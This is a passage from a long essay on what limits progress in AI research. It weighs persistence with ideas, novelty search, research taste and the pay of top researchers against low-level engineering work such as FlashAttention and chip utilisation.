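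Douglas inferred all this from published papers. The timing fits his account less well than he suggests, because the United States barred sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, about seven months before DeepSeek published MLA. In a July 2024 interview, published in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, also gave a different account of how MLA began. He said a young researcher had summarised the main trends in how attention was evolving and "just thought to design an alternative". DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months getting it to work.

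In Schulman's terms, that is an idea-driven start. Liang also said that DeepSeek studied new model designs to get stronger models from limited resources, so the researcher's colleagues would recognise the value of a smaller cache. Limited resources may better explain why DeepSeek put a team on the idea than why the researcher had it. Papers usually present the problem before the solution, even when the solution came first, which makes starting from a problem look more common than it is.

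DeepSeek's next step supports Douglas's point about attachment. MLA had helped make the company famous, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model without it. The new design merges the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one. Some layers read only the most relevant merged entries, while others merge far more tokens at a time and read all the merged entries. The researchers also brought back all three older options: every head shares the same entries, a small window keeps recent tokens uncompressed, and most of the stored numbers take one byte instead of two. At a length of one million tokens, the larger V4 model needs a tenth of the cache of DeepSeek-V3.2.

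*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) reported that DeepSeek had changed the design again, so that layers share cache entries and each number takes only four bits. The main cache took 890 bytes per token for the whole model, 437 times less than in the company's first model. DeepSeek worked on the same problem for more than two years and replaced its solution at least twice.

### When the goal points the wrong way

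Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that pursuing a goal directly can make it harder to reach. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. An evolutionary algorithm tests a population of networks, selects some, and makes slightly altered copies of them for the next round. One version selected the robots that finished closest to the exit. The other, novelty search, selected the robots that finished somewhere new, scoring each by the average distance between its final position and the 15 nearest final positions in the current population and an archive of earlier robots. Novelty search gave no credit for getting closer to the exit, and a run ended when a robot happened to reach it.

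The harder of their two mazes had dead ends close to the exit, so a robot had to move away from the exit before reaching it. Selecting for closeness solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, about as often as selecting robots at random (4), while novelty search solved it in 39. The closeness score kept rewarding robots for going deeper into the dead ends. Novelty search soon ran out of new places for robots to finish there, so it began to favor robots that went elsewhere.

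In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman extend this to invention in general. They argue that the steps towards an ambitious goal rarely look like the goal. Early computers used vacuum tubes, but the people who developed them were interested in things like radio. Someone who set out to build a computer in the nineteenth century would have had no reason to work on vacuum tubes. So choosing steps by how much closer they seem to bring you to the goal tends to exclude the steps that matter. Stanley and Lehman recommend collecting interesting things and seeing what they lead to. They accept that objectives work well for modest aims that people already know roughly how to achieve.

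Schulman's career fits this argument well. Early in his doctorate he wanted a robot to tie knots, and the project's most influential result was his work on a subproblem that came up along the way. Someone trying to build a better chatbot in 2015 would not have started by making a simulated robot run, but that work led to PPO, which OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT.

This might matter to AI companies because the field, in Bricken's comparison, works like a "greedy" evolutionary search. A greedy search takes whichever step improves the score now, the approach that failed in the maze. Karpathy's autoresearch agent is also greedy, so it can't keep a change that makes the model slightly worse now but would allow a larger improvement later.

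The maze results don't transfer easily to training language models, though. A robot's final position is two numbers, and the maze has only so many places to finish. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, so that robots could wander off into open space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 40 runs, compared with 2 when selecting by closeness to the goal. The possible ways to train a language model are much more like the open space. Someone also has to decide what counts as new, and choosing final position as the measure already took some understanding of mazes. Novelty search also needed about 35,000 trials on average to solve the hard maze. At five minutes per trial, which is enough only for a very small language model, that many trials would take one chip four months.

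### When to give up

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence, defends persistence for a different reason. Unlike novelty search, his approach starts with strong beliefs about where to go. He told Patel in November 2025 that a researcher needs a belief about how things must be in order to keep going when experiments contradict it. Someone who always trusts the data will sometimes abandon a correct idea because of a bug they don't know about. They can't tell from the experiment alone whether to keep debugging or conclude that the direction is wrong.

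Schulman, who recommends starting from goals, agrees with him on this. In his experience, switching problems too often is more common than switching too rarely. An idea that could work may show "no signs of life" if a single detail is wrong. Meanwhile a newer idea looks better, mostly because nobody has tried it, and its first results usually disappoint too. He suggests looking back over several months of work. There should be many small dead ends, but most of the time should have gone into projects that produced something. If much of the time went into projects that the researcher abandoned for a newer idea before they had clearly failed, the researcher is giving up too easily.

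Douglas's advice to drop favoured solutions seems to conflict with this, but a simple calculation shows when each is right. Suppose that a good idea fails any given test half the time, because of a bug, a wrong setting or a model that is too small, and that a bad idea always fails. If *g* is the chance that the idea was good to begin with, then after *k* failures that chance has fallen to

*g* × 0.5^*k* / (*g* × 0.5^*k* + 1 − *g*).

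| Failed tests | Idea that began at 5% | Idea that began at 20% | Idea that began at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 11% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3% |

Suppose also that a new idea from the researcher's list has a 5% chance of being good and takes as much work to test as another attempt at the old one. Then the researcher should drop an idea that began at 5% after one failure, even though half of all good ideas fail their first test. An idea that began at 50% still has about a 6% chance after four failures, so it deserves a fifth attempt, but not a sixth. One that began at 95% deserves nine attempts. So a researcher with a long list of hunches should follow Douglas, and one with strong reasons for a particular belief should follow Sutskever until repeated failures make that belief less likely to be right than a new idea.

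This depends heavily on how far researchers can trust their own confidence, which later sections examine. If Shazeer is right that even ideas that seem certain rarely work, few ideas should start with an estimated 50% chance of working. In the 2025 interview, Douglas put Shazeer's success rate at 5% and said he succeeds by trying many things. Sutskever has an impressive record, including the 2012 neural network that transformed image recognition, but his example may make persistence look more reliable than it is, because people who persisted just as firmly with bad ideas don't get asked for advice.

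A researcher also learns little from repeating a failed experiment unless something has changed. The calculation treats each failure as separate evidence, but five runs with the same bug amount to one piece of evidence. When Prime Intellect's agents did not retune the learning rate, for instance, a failure could have come from the old learning rate rather than the new update rule. Before dropping an idea, a researcher can fix the most likely fault and rerun the experiment, or try the idea on a small problem where it ought to succeed. If it fails there too, there is probably a bug, or the researcher has misunderstood the idea.

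Outsiders often can't tell whether a company was right to drop an idea. Meta's researchers published a method called multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead. DeepSeek used it, but Meta left it out of its Llama models. In 2025 Douglas didn't know whether DeepSeek had been quicker to adopt it or Meta had found that it didn't help at scale. DeepSeek kept the method in V4, so the company evidently still found it worthwhile, but that doesn't show the method would have helped Llama.

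Hamming recommended believing a theory enough to go ahead while doubting it enough to notice its faults, as he said great scientists do. Darwin wrote down evidence against his beliefs because he found that he otherwise forgot it. Hamming wanted people to be completely committed to their problem. But he also saw older scientists keep using a technique long after the field had moved on, and he thought researchers should change fields about every seven years. Researchers can easily mistake commitment to a method for commitment to a problem, especially after months of work on that method.

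### Goals that companies can measure

People who work backwards can reasonably reply to Stanley and Lehman that many goals in AI research aren't like the maze. Researchers can calculate how many bytes a cache will take before they train a model, and halving that number is useful even if nobody halves it again. A team can make steady progress on such a goal and check separately that the model's quality hasn't suffered. Stanley and Lehman accept objectives for modest aims like these, and a company with a few months until its next model has good reason to prefer such aims.

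Their critics can reply that a list of faults comes from existing models, so it helps researchers improve the current design but gives them little idea of what might replace it. Schulman's argument for goals is also weaker when rivals have the same goals. His work on a running robot led him to questions that others weren't asking, whereas every company serving long texts can see that the cache is too big. An unidentified AI researcher quoted in the introduction to Liang's interview said that most companies would have rejected a new form of attention at the planning stage because they lacked confidence.

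Some researchers set aside a fixed share of time for ideas without an obvious use. Hamming spent about 10% of his working time, on Friday afternoons, on large questions. Schulman suggested spending one day a week on something completely different, though he hadn't tried it himself. DeepSeek did something similar with computing power. Liang said in 2024 that anyone there could use the training chips for an idea without asking permission, and that management assigned people and chips only once the idea showed promise, so the researcher who thought of MLA didn't need to show in advance which problem it would solve.

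## The case that research taste is the scarce skill

Even at DeepSeek, managers had to judge which ideas deserved a team. Many researchers think a shortage of this judgement, which they call research taste, limits progress more than anything else. They argue that ideas are plentiful, chips are limited and agents have made code much easier to write, so the hard part is knowing which experiments to run.

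Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) mentions an extreme use of taste, the "yolo run", in which a researcher puts many ambitious changes into one training run and relies on intuition that they will work together. Most people would have to test the changes one by one. If each of ten changes had a 90% chance of doing no harm, all ten would be harmless only 35% of the time, so a yolo run makes sense only for someone who guesses much better than that.

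### How people acquire taste

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, uses "research taste" to mean judgement at every stage of a project. He thinks taste is mostly learned, and he breaks it into parts. Intuition is the quick feeling that a direction is promising or that an explanation is too neat. A conceptual framework is detailed knowledge of how the subject works, which lets the researcher check a hunch by reasoning. The strategic picture is a sense of what other people have tried and which advances would make further ones possible.

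When the new update rule stops helping at the third model size, an experienced researcher might intuitively suspect the number format. They use the conceptual framework to judge whether a coarse format could plausibly cause a loss of that size, and which rerun would show it. They need the strategic picture to decide whether the rule is worth fixing.

Nanda adds conviction to the list because researchers need some to get through setbacks, but he warns that people usually become confident long before their intuitions become accurate. This is a problem for anyone following Sutskever's advice to persist with a strong belief. A beginner may feel 50% sure of an idea that deserves 5% confidence, and in that case should drop it after one failure rather than five.

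Nanda compares learning taste to training a neural network, which needs many examples. A small experiment produces a result within hours or days, but it may take months to learn whether a problem was a good choice. A researcher who gets a result every working day sees about 250 a year, while one who finishes a project every four months sees how about three choices of problem turned out. Experimental taste, the skill of designing and interpreting experiments, should therefore develop much sooner than skill at choosing problems. To learn more from each example, Nanda recommends writing down a prediction before the result arrives and guessing what a mentor will say before asking.

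Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses the word more narrowly, to mean the ability to choose good problems. In Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), he suggests ways to get far more feedback than a few finished projects a year can provide, at the price of lower quality:

1. Write a list of ideas, have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements.
2. When someone else tries an idea you had, compare the result with what you expected.
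3. Interview other researchers about how they pick problems.
4. Read the history of science, and ask why some people pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored.
5. Ask where your own research community has been wrong in recent years, and make the best case for a rival group's view.

The second exercise is probably the most valuable, because it is the only one that compares the researcher's own ideas with what happened when somebody tried them. The ideas also take no extra work to produce, since anyone who brainstorms seriously has tens or hundreds for each one they test. A mentor's ratings are quicker to get, but the student learns to agree with the mentor, who may be wrong.

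### A stock that loses value

Oliver Sourbut, who has written about automating machine learning research, treats taste as something like a stock of capital. Researchers build it up by observing experiments, their own or other people's. It loses value partly because people forget, but mainly because the field moves into conditions where the old lessons no longer hold. A researcher who knew which changes helped small models in 2020 may have poor instincts about reinforcement learning on large ones.

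A simple equation captures the idea:

*S*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *d*)*S*ₜ + *aE*ₜ

Here *S* is the stock of taste, *E* the number of experiments observed in a year, *a* the amount learned from each, and *d* the fraction of the stock that goes out of date each year. If *E* stays constant, the stock settles at *aE*/*d*, so doubling either *E* or *a* doubles it. If *d* were 30%, a researcher who stopped seeing new experiments would have about half of their taste left after two years and about a quarter after four.

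On this view, experiments produce results and also improve later choices of experiment. If the hit rate rose in proportion to the number of experiments already run, twice as many experiments would eventually produce four times as many useful results. The actual gain must be smaller, but the model still makes it hard to say that taste is scarce instead of computing power. Part of the reason few people have good taste may be that few have seen enough large experiments.

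Sourbut doubts that thinking harder can replace experience. Suppose the quality of a researcher's proposals follows a bell curve, and the researcher can always pick the best one. On average, the best of 10 will be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 will be 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 will be 3.2 above, so each tenfold increase in effort gains less than the last. Sourbut allows that refining earlier proposals might do better than generating new ones. People can also learn from textbooks, interviews and records of old experiments, though that knowledge goes out of date too.

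### Taste as a multiplier on computing power

The formal argument for taste is short. If *N* is the number of experiments a company runs and *s* the share that turn out to be worth running, then

useful results = *N* × *s*.

A company that runs 1,000 experiments with a 2% hit rate gets 20 useful results. It can get 40 by doubling its experiment compute or by raising the hit rate to 4%. A researcher who doubles the hit rate therefore needs half as much experiment compute as a colleague to reach the same result (a compute multiplier of two). This makes them valuable to a company that spends billions on chips.

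The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, builds this idea into its forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates when AI systems will automate coding, and how quickly they will then take over the rest of AI research. It defines taste as skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Research effort in the model is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, which depends on chips and coding labour. So doubling taste doubles research effort, but doubling experiment compute doesn't. By default, the model raises compute to the power of 0.65 before combining it with labour, so twice the compute increases throughput by at most 57%. A company would need at least 2.9 times the compute to match a doubling of taste. (A later section examines how much extra computing power really helps.)

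The median researcher at a leading company has a taste of 1 by definition. In the original settings, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile had a taste of 3.7. Between them, taste rises by a factor of about 1.5 for each standard deviation, so someone with better taste than 84% of their colleagues gets about 50% more from the same experiments.

The gap between median and top researchers matters most once AI systems start choosing experiments. In the model, their taste moves up the same scale by a fixed number of standard deviations each time training becomes ten times more effective, through more chips or better algorithms. The larger the gap, the more each step up the scale is worth. Better taste leads to better algorithms, which produce AI systems with even better taste. But ideas also get harder to find as the field advances. With the December 2025 settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters,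 each doubling of research speed from taste alone took 20% longer than the one before in the median case. In 38% of simulations, each doubling took less time than the one before.

### Where the gap between researchers comes from

The estimated gap between the best and median researchers matters a lot, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from a survey in *Takeoff Forecast*, for which Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) questioned eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best people rather than as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, higher than the 4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed beforehand. Choosing experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25, leaving about 1.9 for everything else.

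The eight respondents were imagining hypothetical companies. They may also have been thinking of colleagues with famous successes, in which case the survey partly measures reputation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland raised his estimate of the gap from 3.7 to 4, influenced by a then-unpublished test of research taste from P-Zero Research. Daniel Kokotajlo already used about 4, and Brendan Halstead, a newer member of the group, chose 4.35. The three estimates are close, but the forecasters work together and rely on much of the same evidence. A survey of 12 people roughly supports the assumption that taste rises by a constant factor per standard deviation. The forecasters acknowledge these limitations, and the AI Futures Project describes many of the model's settings as intuitive guesses.

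The model also averages taste across a company's researchers. In a company of 1,000, replacing a median researcher with one whose taste is 3.7 times the median raises the average by 0.27%. This probably understates the new person's effect if they decide what hundreds of others work on.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also believe that AI systems could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than the best people. A higher hit rate alone can't produce a gain that large. About 3% of the changes Karpathy's agent tried helped, so an agent whose every change helped would do only 35 times better. The best people presumably have higher hit rates, which leaves even less room for improvement. Most of a thousandfold gain would have to come from finding experiments with far bigger results, such as those that replace a whole design rather than improve a setting. That might be possible, but a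 survey about ordinary differences between colleagues doesn't help much in estimating it.

### What companies pay

Companies' pay offers suggest how highly they value top researchers. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, top pay in the field had reached about $500,000 by 2017, and leading software engineers were getting more than $700,000 around 2023. In the summer of 2025, Meta began recruiting from its rivals to build a new laboratory. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported offers worth more than $100 million in the first year, and up to $300 million over four years. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* put Meta's typical offer for the team at $200 million over four years, 100 times what the recruits' peers earned, and reported that some leaders at OpenAI had turned down a billion dollars. Another reported offer, of $250 million, described in Schneier on Security's *Academia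 and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026), went to a researcher who had co-founded a start-up that trained agents to use computers.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Lessin (2025), in *Inside Zuckerberg’s AI Playbook*, that many of the reported figures were inaccurate. He still argued that a company planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing should do whatever it takes to get the "50 or 70" best researchers, because their pay is small by comparison. At $200 million each, 70 people would cost $14 billion over four years. He wanted the smallest group that could hold the whole project in their heads. He also said that recruits ask for the fewest people reporting to them and the most chips. If Sourbut is right, the chips also let them keep their taste up to date.

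Such pay could make sense for a researcher who directs enough of a company's spending on experiments. Suppose a company spends $5 billion a year on experiments and 100 people each direct $50 million of it. Someone whose choices are 10% better than their replacement's is then worth about $5 million a year. An offer of $200 million over four years costs $50 million a year. To be worth that, one of the 100 would have to choose twice as well as their replacement, while someone who directed the whole budget would have to choose only 1% better.

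| Budget the researcher steers | Improvement worth $5 million a year | Improvement worth $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 100% |
| $500 million | 1% | 10% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 1% |

Zuckerberg described a small group with a huge budget. In such a group, even modest differences in taste could justify enormous pay, so we can't infer how much better the recruits are from the size of the offers.

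Economists use the term "superstar effect" for cases where small differences in ability produce large differences in pay. Epoch AI explains that this happens when one person's work reaches a huge market and a larger number of slightly worse people can't replace them. It estimates that superstar researchers earn over $30 million a year, more than ten times as much as most colleagues at the same companies. In its example, a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help, because they all get their insights from the same two experiments.

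The example depends heavily on that last assumption. Suppose instead that there are three insights to find, and that each very good researcher independently has a two-thirds chance of spotting any one of them. Two such researchers would find 2.7 on average, nearly as many as the superstar. People who trained in the same places may well miss the same insights, but a company could then look for someone with a different background, who might cost far less than a superstar.

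### Other reasons to pay so much

A company that hires a famous researcher gets more than taste. Epoch AI points out that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run. If a recruit can say that a $50 million experiment failed, the new employer saves $50 million, even if the recruit has no particular talent. Many top researchers also manage teams. Well-known researchers attract others, which was useful to Meta because it was building a team from scratch. SemiAnalysis thought Meta's hiring also hurt its rivals by driving up what they had to pay their own staff, including those who stayed.

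The scarce skill could also be engineering. Zuckerberg said he was recruiting engineers for data and infrastructure as well as researchers, and some of the most sought-after people are good at both research and engineering. If productivity is the product of three skills, including taste, someone twice as good as a colleague at all three is eight times as productive, but taste accounts for only a factor of two.

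High pay may also depend more on a company's budget than on the people it hires. *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M* compares Meta with Netflix, which expected to spend $18 billion on content in a year and could easily afford above-market salaries for its 14,000 employees. A manufacturer like Foxconn, with over a million workers, has to control its wages closely.

The companies may also be wrong. Zuckerberg counted five or six places with many great researchers. When several of them bid for the same person, the one that overrates that person most tends to win. The offers are good evidence that executives believe in large differences between researchers, but weaker evidence that the differences exist. They also don't independently support the estimates in *Takeoff Forecast*, because Kokotajlo and Lifland had already used salary differences to argue that researchers vary a lot.

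### Could it be luck?

A sceptic can go further and doubt that reputations for taste reflect any skill. Imagine 1,000 researchers who have the same taste. Each makes five big bets, and each bet has a 10% chance of paying off. About nine of the researchers will succeed at least three times. Colleagues will admire their judgement, but their next bet will still have a 10% chance of paying off.

A researcher with one famous result also gets more chips and stronger collaborators, which make the next success more likely. With five times the chips, a researcher with an ordinary hit rate will produce five times as many successes, and few people outside the company will know how many experiments it took.

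Advice from successful people has the same problem. *Research Taste Exercises* includes a comment from Christian Szegedy, who co-invented the widely used training technique batch normalisation. He said most of his mistakes came from listening to respected mentors, and most of his best work began as ideas everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias. As with Sutskever's advice, nobody hears from the people for whom it failed. *A Model of Research Skill* draws on interviews with people who had done good research, so it can't show whether unsuccessful researchers had the same habits.

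Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some parts of taste are knowledge. Someone who has seen a low-precision number format ruin three experiments will check for it in the fourth. Prime Intellect's comparison of agents also suggests that some ways of choosing and carrying out experiments are clearly better than others. It is harder to tell whether the best-known researchers are much better than their less famous colleagues, who have the same knowledge and tools.

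Track records alone are a poor way to tell talent from luck. If 100 of the 1,000 researchers had real talent and a 30% chance of success with each bet, while the others had slightly under 8%, the average would still be 10%. About 20 people would then have three or more successes, compared with nine when everyone was equal. An observer who didn't already know the exact odds would struggle to tell the two cases apart by counting these stars. But the stars' next bets would succeed about 26% of the time if talent is real, and 10% if it isn't. A better test is how researchers do after they become famous, measured per unit of experiment compute so that extra chips aren't mistaken for better judgement.

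Companies could collect better data than this. They could ask researchers for a probability before each experiment and score the forecasts, as in the tests described in a later section. They could also test a random sample of the ideas their best people rejected, to estimate how many good ideas those people miss. If accepted ideas worked 10% of the time and rejected ones 5%, about 435 experiments of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That was a lot of work for a human team, but an agent like Karpathy's could run that many small experiments within days. Large experiments are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, so taste in choosing them, which companies value most, would remain the hardest to measure.

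Researchers who change employers provide a natural experiment for telling taste apart from trade secrets. If a recruit brings mainly trade secrets, the benefit should fade within a year or two as the secrets go out of date. A recruit with good taste should keep making discoveries, as long as they have enough chips to keep learning. Meta's hiring drive is hard to use as a test because the company changed too much else at the same time. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), a review written a year after the drive, describes "the most aggressive compute ramp we've ever seen" over the same period. If Meta's models improve, outsiders won't be able to tell how much of the improvement came from the recruits and how much from the chips.

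## The case that low-level engineering sets the pace

Labs can run more experiments by buying more chips or by getting more work out of the ones they have. In large training runs, chips often do less than half of the arithmetic they are capable of, because they spend so much time waiting for data or for each other. Low-level engineering, the work on the code closest to the hardware, recovers some of that lost capacity. People who think it sets the pace of progress argue that good ideas and good taste achieve little when every experiment takes longer than it should.

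### What better use of the chips is worth

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, so

experiments per day = 86,400 × *C* × *F* × *u* / (6*ND*).

Here *C* is the number of chips, *F* the most operations each can do in a second, *u* the utilisation, and 86,400 the number of seconds in a day.

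Suppose a team has 1,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Each experiment trains a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. At 30% utilisation the team can run 216 experiments a day, and at 45% it can run 324. Running 324 a day at 30% utilisation would take another 500 chips.

Each experiment also finishes sooner. On eight chips, one of these runs takes about 14 hours at 30% and just over 9 hours at 45%. At 45%, a run started at 9 a.m. ends at about 6:15 p.m. instead of 11 p.m., so the researcher can launch the next one before going home.

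Gaps of this size have existed between real models. In 2022, Google calculated a utilisation of 46% for its PaLM model, compared with 30% for a model of about the same size that Microsoft and Nvidia had trained the year before. The two models ran on different chips, so engineering may not explain the whole difference. Meta reported between 38% and 43% for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

### How FlashAttention saves time

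FlashAttention, one of the best-known kernels (routines that run on a chip), speeds up attention by moving less data. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory, but each of its 132 processors has only a few hundred kilobytes of much faster memory beside it. Anything that doesn't fit there has to go to main memory and back.

Attention compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens, which gives a score for each pair. A function called softmax turns a token's scores into weights that add up to one, and the model uses the weights to average the values. The ordinary way to do this has three stages:

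1. Compute every score and write the whole grid of them to main memory.
2. Read the grid back, turn the scores into weights, and write the weights to main memory.
3. Read the weights back and use them to average the values.

For a text of 8,192 tokens, the grid has 67 million entries for each attention head. At two bytes per entry, it takes up 134 megabytes. It moves between the processors and main memory four times, for a total of 537 megabytes. The queries, keys, values and results take up about 8 megabytes altogether if each is a list of 128 numbers. An H100 needs about 160 microseconds to move the grid four times, but only about 35 microseconds to do the arithmetic.

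The obvious remedy is to work on small blocks that fit in the fast memory and never store the grid. The difficulty is that each weight depends on all of a token's scores, because softmax divides the exponential of one score by the sum of the exponentials of all of them. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, got around this by keeping three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far, *m*; the sum of the exponentials, *ℓ*; and the weighted sum of the values, *o*. When a new block of keys and values arrives, the routine computes the new scores *s*ⱼ, finds the new largest score *m*′, and updates the other two:

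*ℓ*′ = e^(*m* − *m*′) *ℓ* + Σ e^(*s*ⱼ − *m*′)

*o*′ = e^(*m* − *m*′) *o* + Σ e^(*s*ⱼ − *m*′) *v*ⱼ

After the last block, it divides *o* by *ℓ* and writes only the result to main memory. Subtracting the largest score keeps the exponentials from growing too big for the number format. For example, if the first block has scores of 1 and 2, then *m* is 2 and *ℓ* is e⁻¹ + 1, or 1.368. If the next block has a single score of 3, the routine multiplies 1.368 by e⁻¹ and adds 1, which gives 1.503, the same answer as computing all three together.

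Training uses the attention weights a second time, to work out how to adjust the parameters. An ordinary routine stores them for this, while FlashAttention recalculates them block by block. In a test with a GPT-2 model on an A100, the chip before the H100, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic but moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3, and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. Training as a whole sped up by less, since attention is only part of it. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with a popular software library, and BERT-large trained 15% faster than the existing record.

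Apart from rounding, FlashAttention gives exactly the same answer as ordinary attention. A faster way to do the same calculation needs far less testing before it goes into the main training run than a new update rule, which might stop helping at larger model sizes. Two Nvidia researchers had already published the mathematical idea, the running sum, in 2018, so the gain in 2022 came largely from turning it into a fast routine for training.

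Engineers have to keep rewriting low-level code as the hardware changes. FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of an H100's maximum speed, while FlashAttention-3, written for that chip in 2024, reached 75%. In the NanoGPT speedrun, early records came mostly from changes to the model's design, but low-level chip code has contributed more to later ones.

### Number formats, splitting, failures and serving

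An H100 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and 8-bit numbers take half as long to move. But in a common 8-bit format, neighbouring values can be 12.5% apart. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8 bits by giving each small block of numbers its own scale, so that one large value didn't force the rest down towards zero. In tests on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's. A coarser format changes the result, so it needs this kind of testing, and it can cause the silent faults that Shazeer described.

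Large models also have to run on many chips. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.1 terabytes, as much as 14 H100s hold. One solution is to split the layers into stages on different chips and pass pieces of a batch from stage to stage, as on an assembly line. With *p* stages and *m* pieces, the chips are idle for a fraction (*p* − 1)/(*m* + *p* − 1) of the time while the line fills and empties. With eight stages and eight pieces, that is 47%. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces reduces it to 18%, but each chip runs less efficiently on smaller pieces.

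The best arrangement depends on the model's design, so an unusual design may run slowly until somebody rewrites the code for it. A researcher who compares a good but unusual design with a well-tuned baseline may drop it because nobody has engineered it properly. In 2020 the researcher Sara Hooker named a broader version of this problem the "hardware lottery", in which some ideas win because they suit the available hardware and software.

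Failures matter most in big runs. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. After each one, the run has to restart from its last saved copy. If saving takes *s* minutes and failures come every *M* minutes on average, the run wastes the least time by saving about every √(2*sM*) minutes. At Meta's failure rate, a run with a one-minute save should save every 19 minutes, and it loses about 11% of its time to saving and repeated work. With a five-second save, the loss falls to about 3%. At the same failure rate per chip, an experiment on eight chips would fail only once in nine months, so researchers who run small tests gain little from better recovery.

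More efficient serving code can free chips for experiments. Suppose a company uses half of its chips for serving, a quarter for main training runs and a quarter for experiments. If engineers serve the same users with a fifth fewer chips, they free a tenth of the total, enough to give experiments 1.4 times as many chips. If demand is growing, the company may well use the freed chips to serve new users instead. Reinforcement learning depends on the same kind of code, because the model has to generate its attempts before anything can score them.

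### What Douglas and Bricken disagreed about

Douglas did this kind of work himself, but he told Patel in 2024 that a lack of computing power for experiments and a lack of taste in choosing them held Gemini back more than engineering did. Bricken immediately limited that claim to Gemini. His interpretability team wanted to keep hiring talented engineers, and he called the shortage of them a big bottleneck.

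They could both be right about their own teams. A team can't run more experiments than its people can build or its chips can handle. Suppose two teams each have enough chips to run 20 experiments a week, but one can build 30 and the other only 5. An engineer who builds two more a week adds nothing to the first team's output but raises the second's from 5 to 7, or 40%.

Bricken's team was probably more like the second one. He said its work was at such an early stage that researchers had to get every detail right and think through everything that might have gone wrong. For example, if they strengthened one feature inside a model to see how its output changed, the result could depend on whether they had included layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the model. He also used "engineering" loosely, to mean the skill of running an experiment quickly, interpreting it and trying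 the next thing. He said much of this was research, and it overlaps with experimental taste.

Low-level engineering can get more computing power out of the same chips, though Douglas's answer treats engineering and computing power as separate limits. In the example, the team with chips for 20 experiments gains nothing from someone who writes experiment code, but it can run all 30 if an engineer raises its chip utilisation from 30% to 45%. A shortage of chips is therefore a reason to want more low-level engineers. Douglas called performance work "comparatively easier but harder in other respects" than working out why an idea had failed, and said it involved a lot of difficult low-level engineering.

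The gains from this work are limited, because better utilisation alone can make a run at 45% utilisation at most 2.2 times as fast, whereas a company can keep buying chips. If Douglas's guess that Gemini would be five times faster with ten times the computing power also holds for small increases, raising utilisation from 30% to 45% would speed the programme up by about a third. That is a large gain for the work of a few people, but it would be hard to repeat many times on the same chips.

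### Why Google didn't just add engineers

Douglas asked why, if engineering was the main limit and the work was so valuable, Gemini couldn't take on hundreds or thousands more people. Google had around 180,000 or 200,000 employees, and he thought the company should want to use that advantage. He called working out how to do so a very complex organisational problem.

The number of chips partly sets the pace of research. If 10,000 chips serve 1,000 researchers instead of 100, each researcher's share falls from 100 chips to 10, and the additional people mostly lengthen the queue to use them.

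Larger groups are also harder to coordinate. A group of 10 people contains 45 pairs, and a group of 1,000 contains almost half a million. Not every pair needs to talk, but in a shared code base, someone who changes how the model is split across chips can break an experiment they have never heard of. The people already doing the work also have to take time from it to teach newcomers. The software engineer Fred Brooks made this argument in 1975, when he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

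Most software engineers are not low-level engineers. Someone who builds excellent web pages may never have thought about how long data takes to reach a processor. There may also be too little code to divide among many engineers. Douglas cited a remark by the programmer John Carmack that 10,000 lines might be enough to write an AI, and thought this plausible for a training code base stripped to its essentials.

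Engineering can hold back research even when engineers are plentiful, because these obstacles may make one person who understands both the chips and the model far more useful than a hundred who don't.

Douglas expected AI to remove some of the obstacles. He thought a model that could read a whole code base at once would need no time to become familiar with it, and that it might become easier to bring an AI system up to speed than another person. Agents therefore offer a partial test of what would have happened if Google had been able to use all those engineers. However, agents don't add chips for experiments, and they need chips to run.

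### What agents have changed

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. That figure excludes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when those are included. The 80% figure doesn't measure how difficult the code was, so people could still have been writing most of the difficult code.

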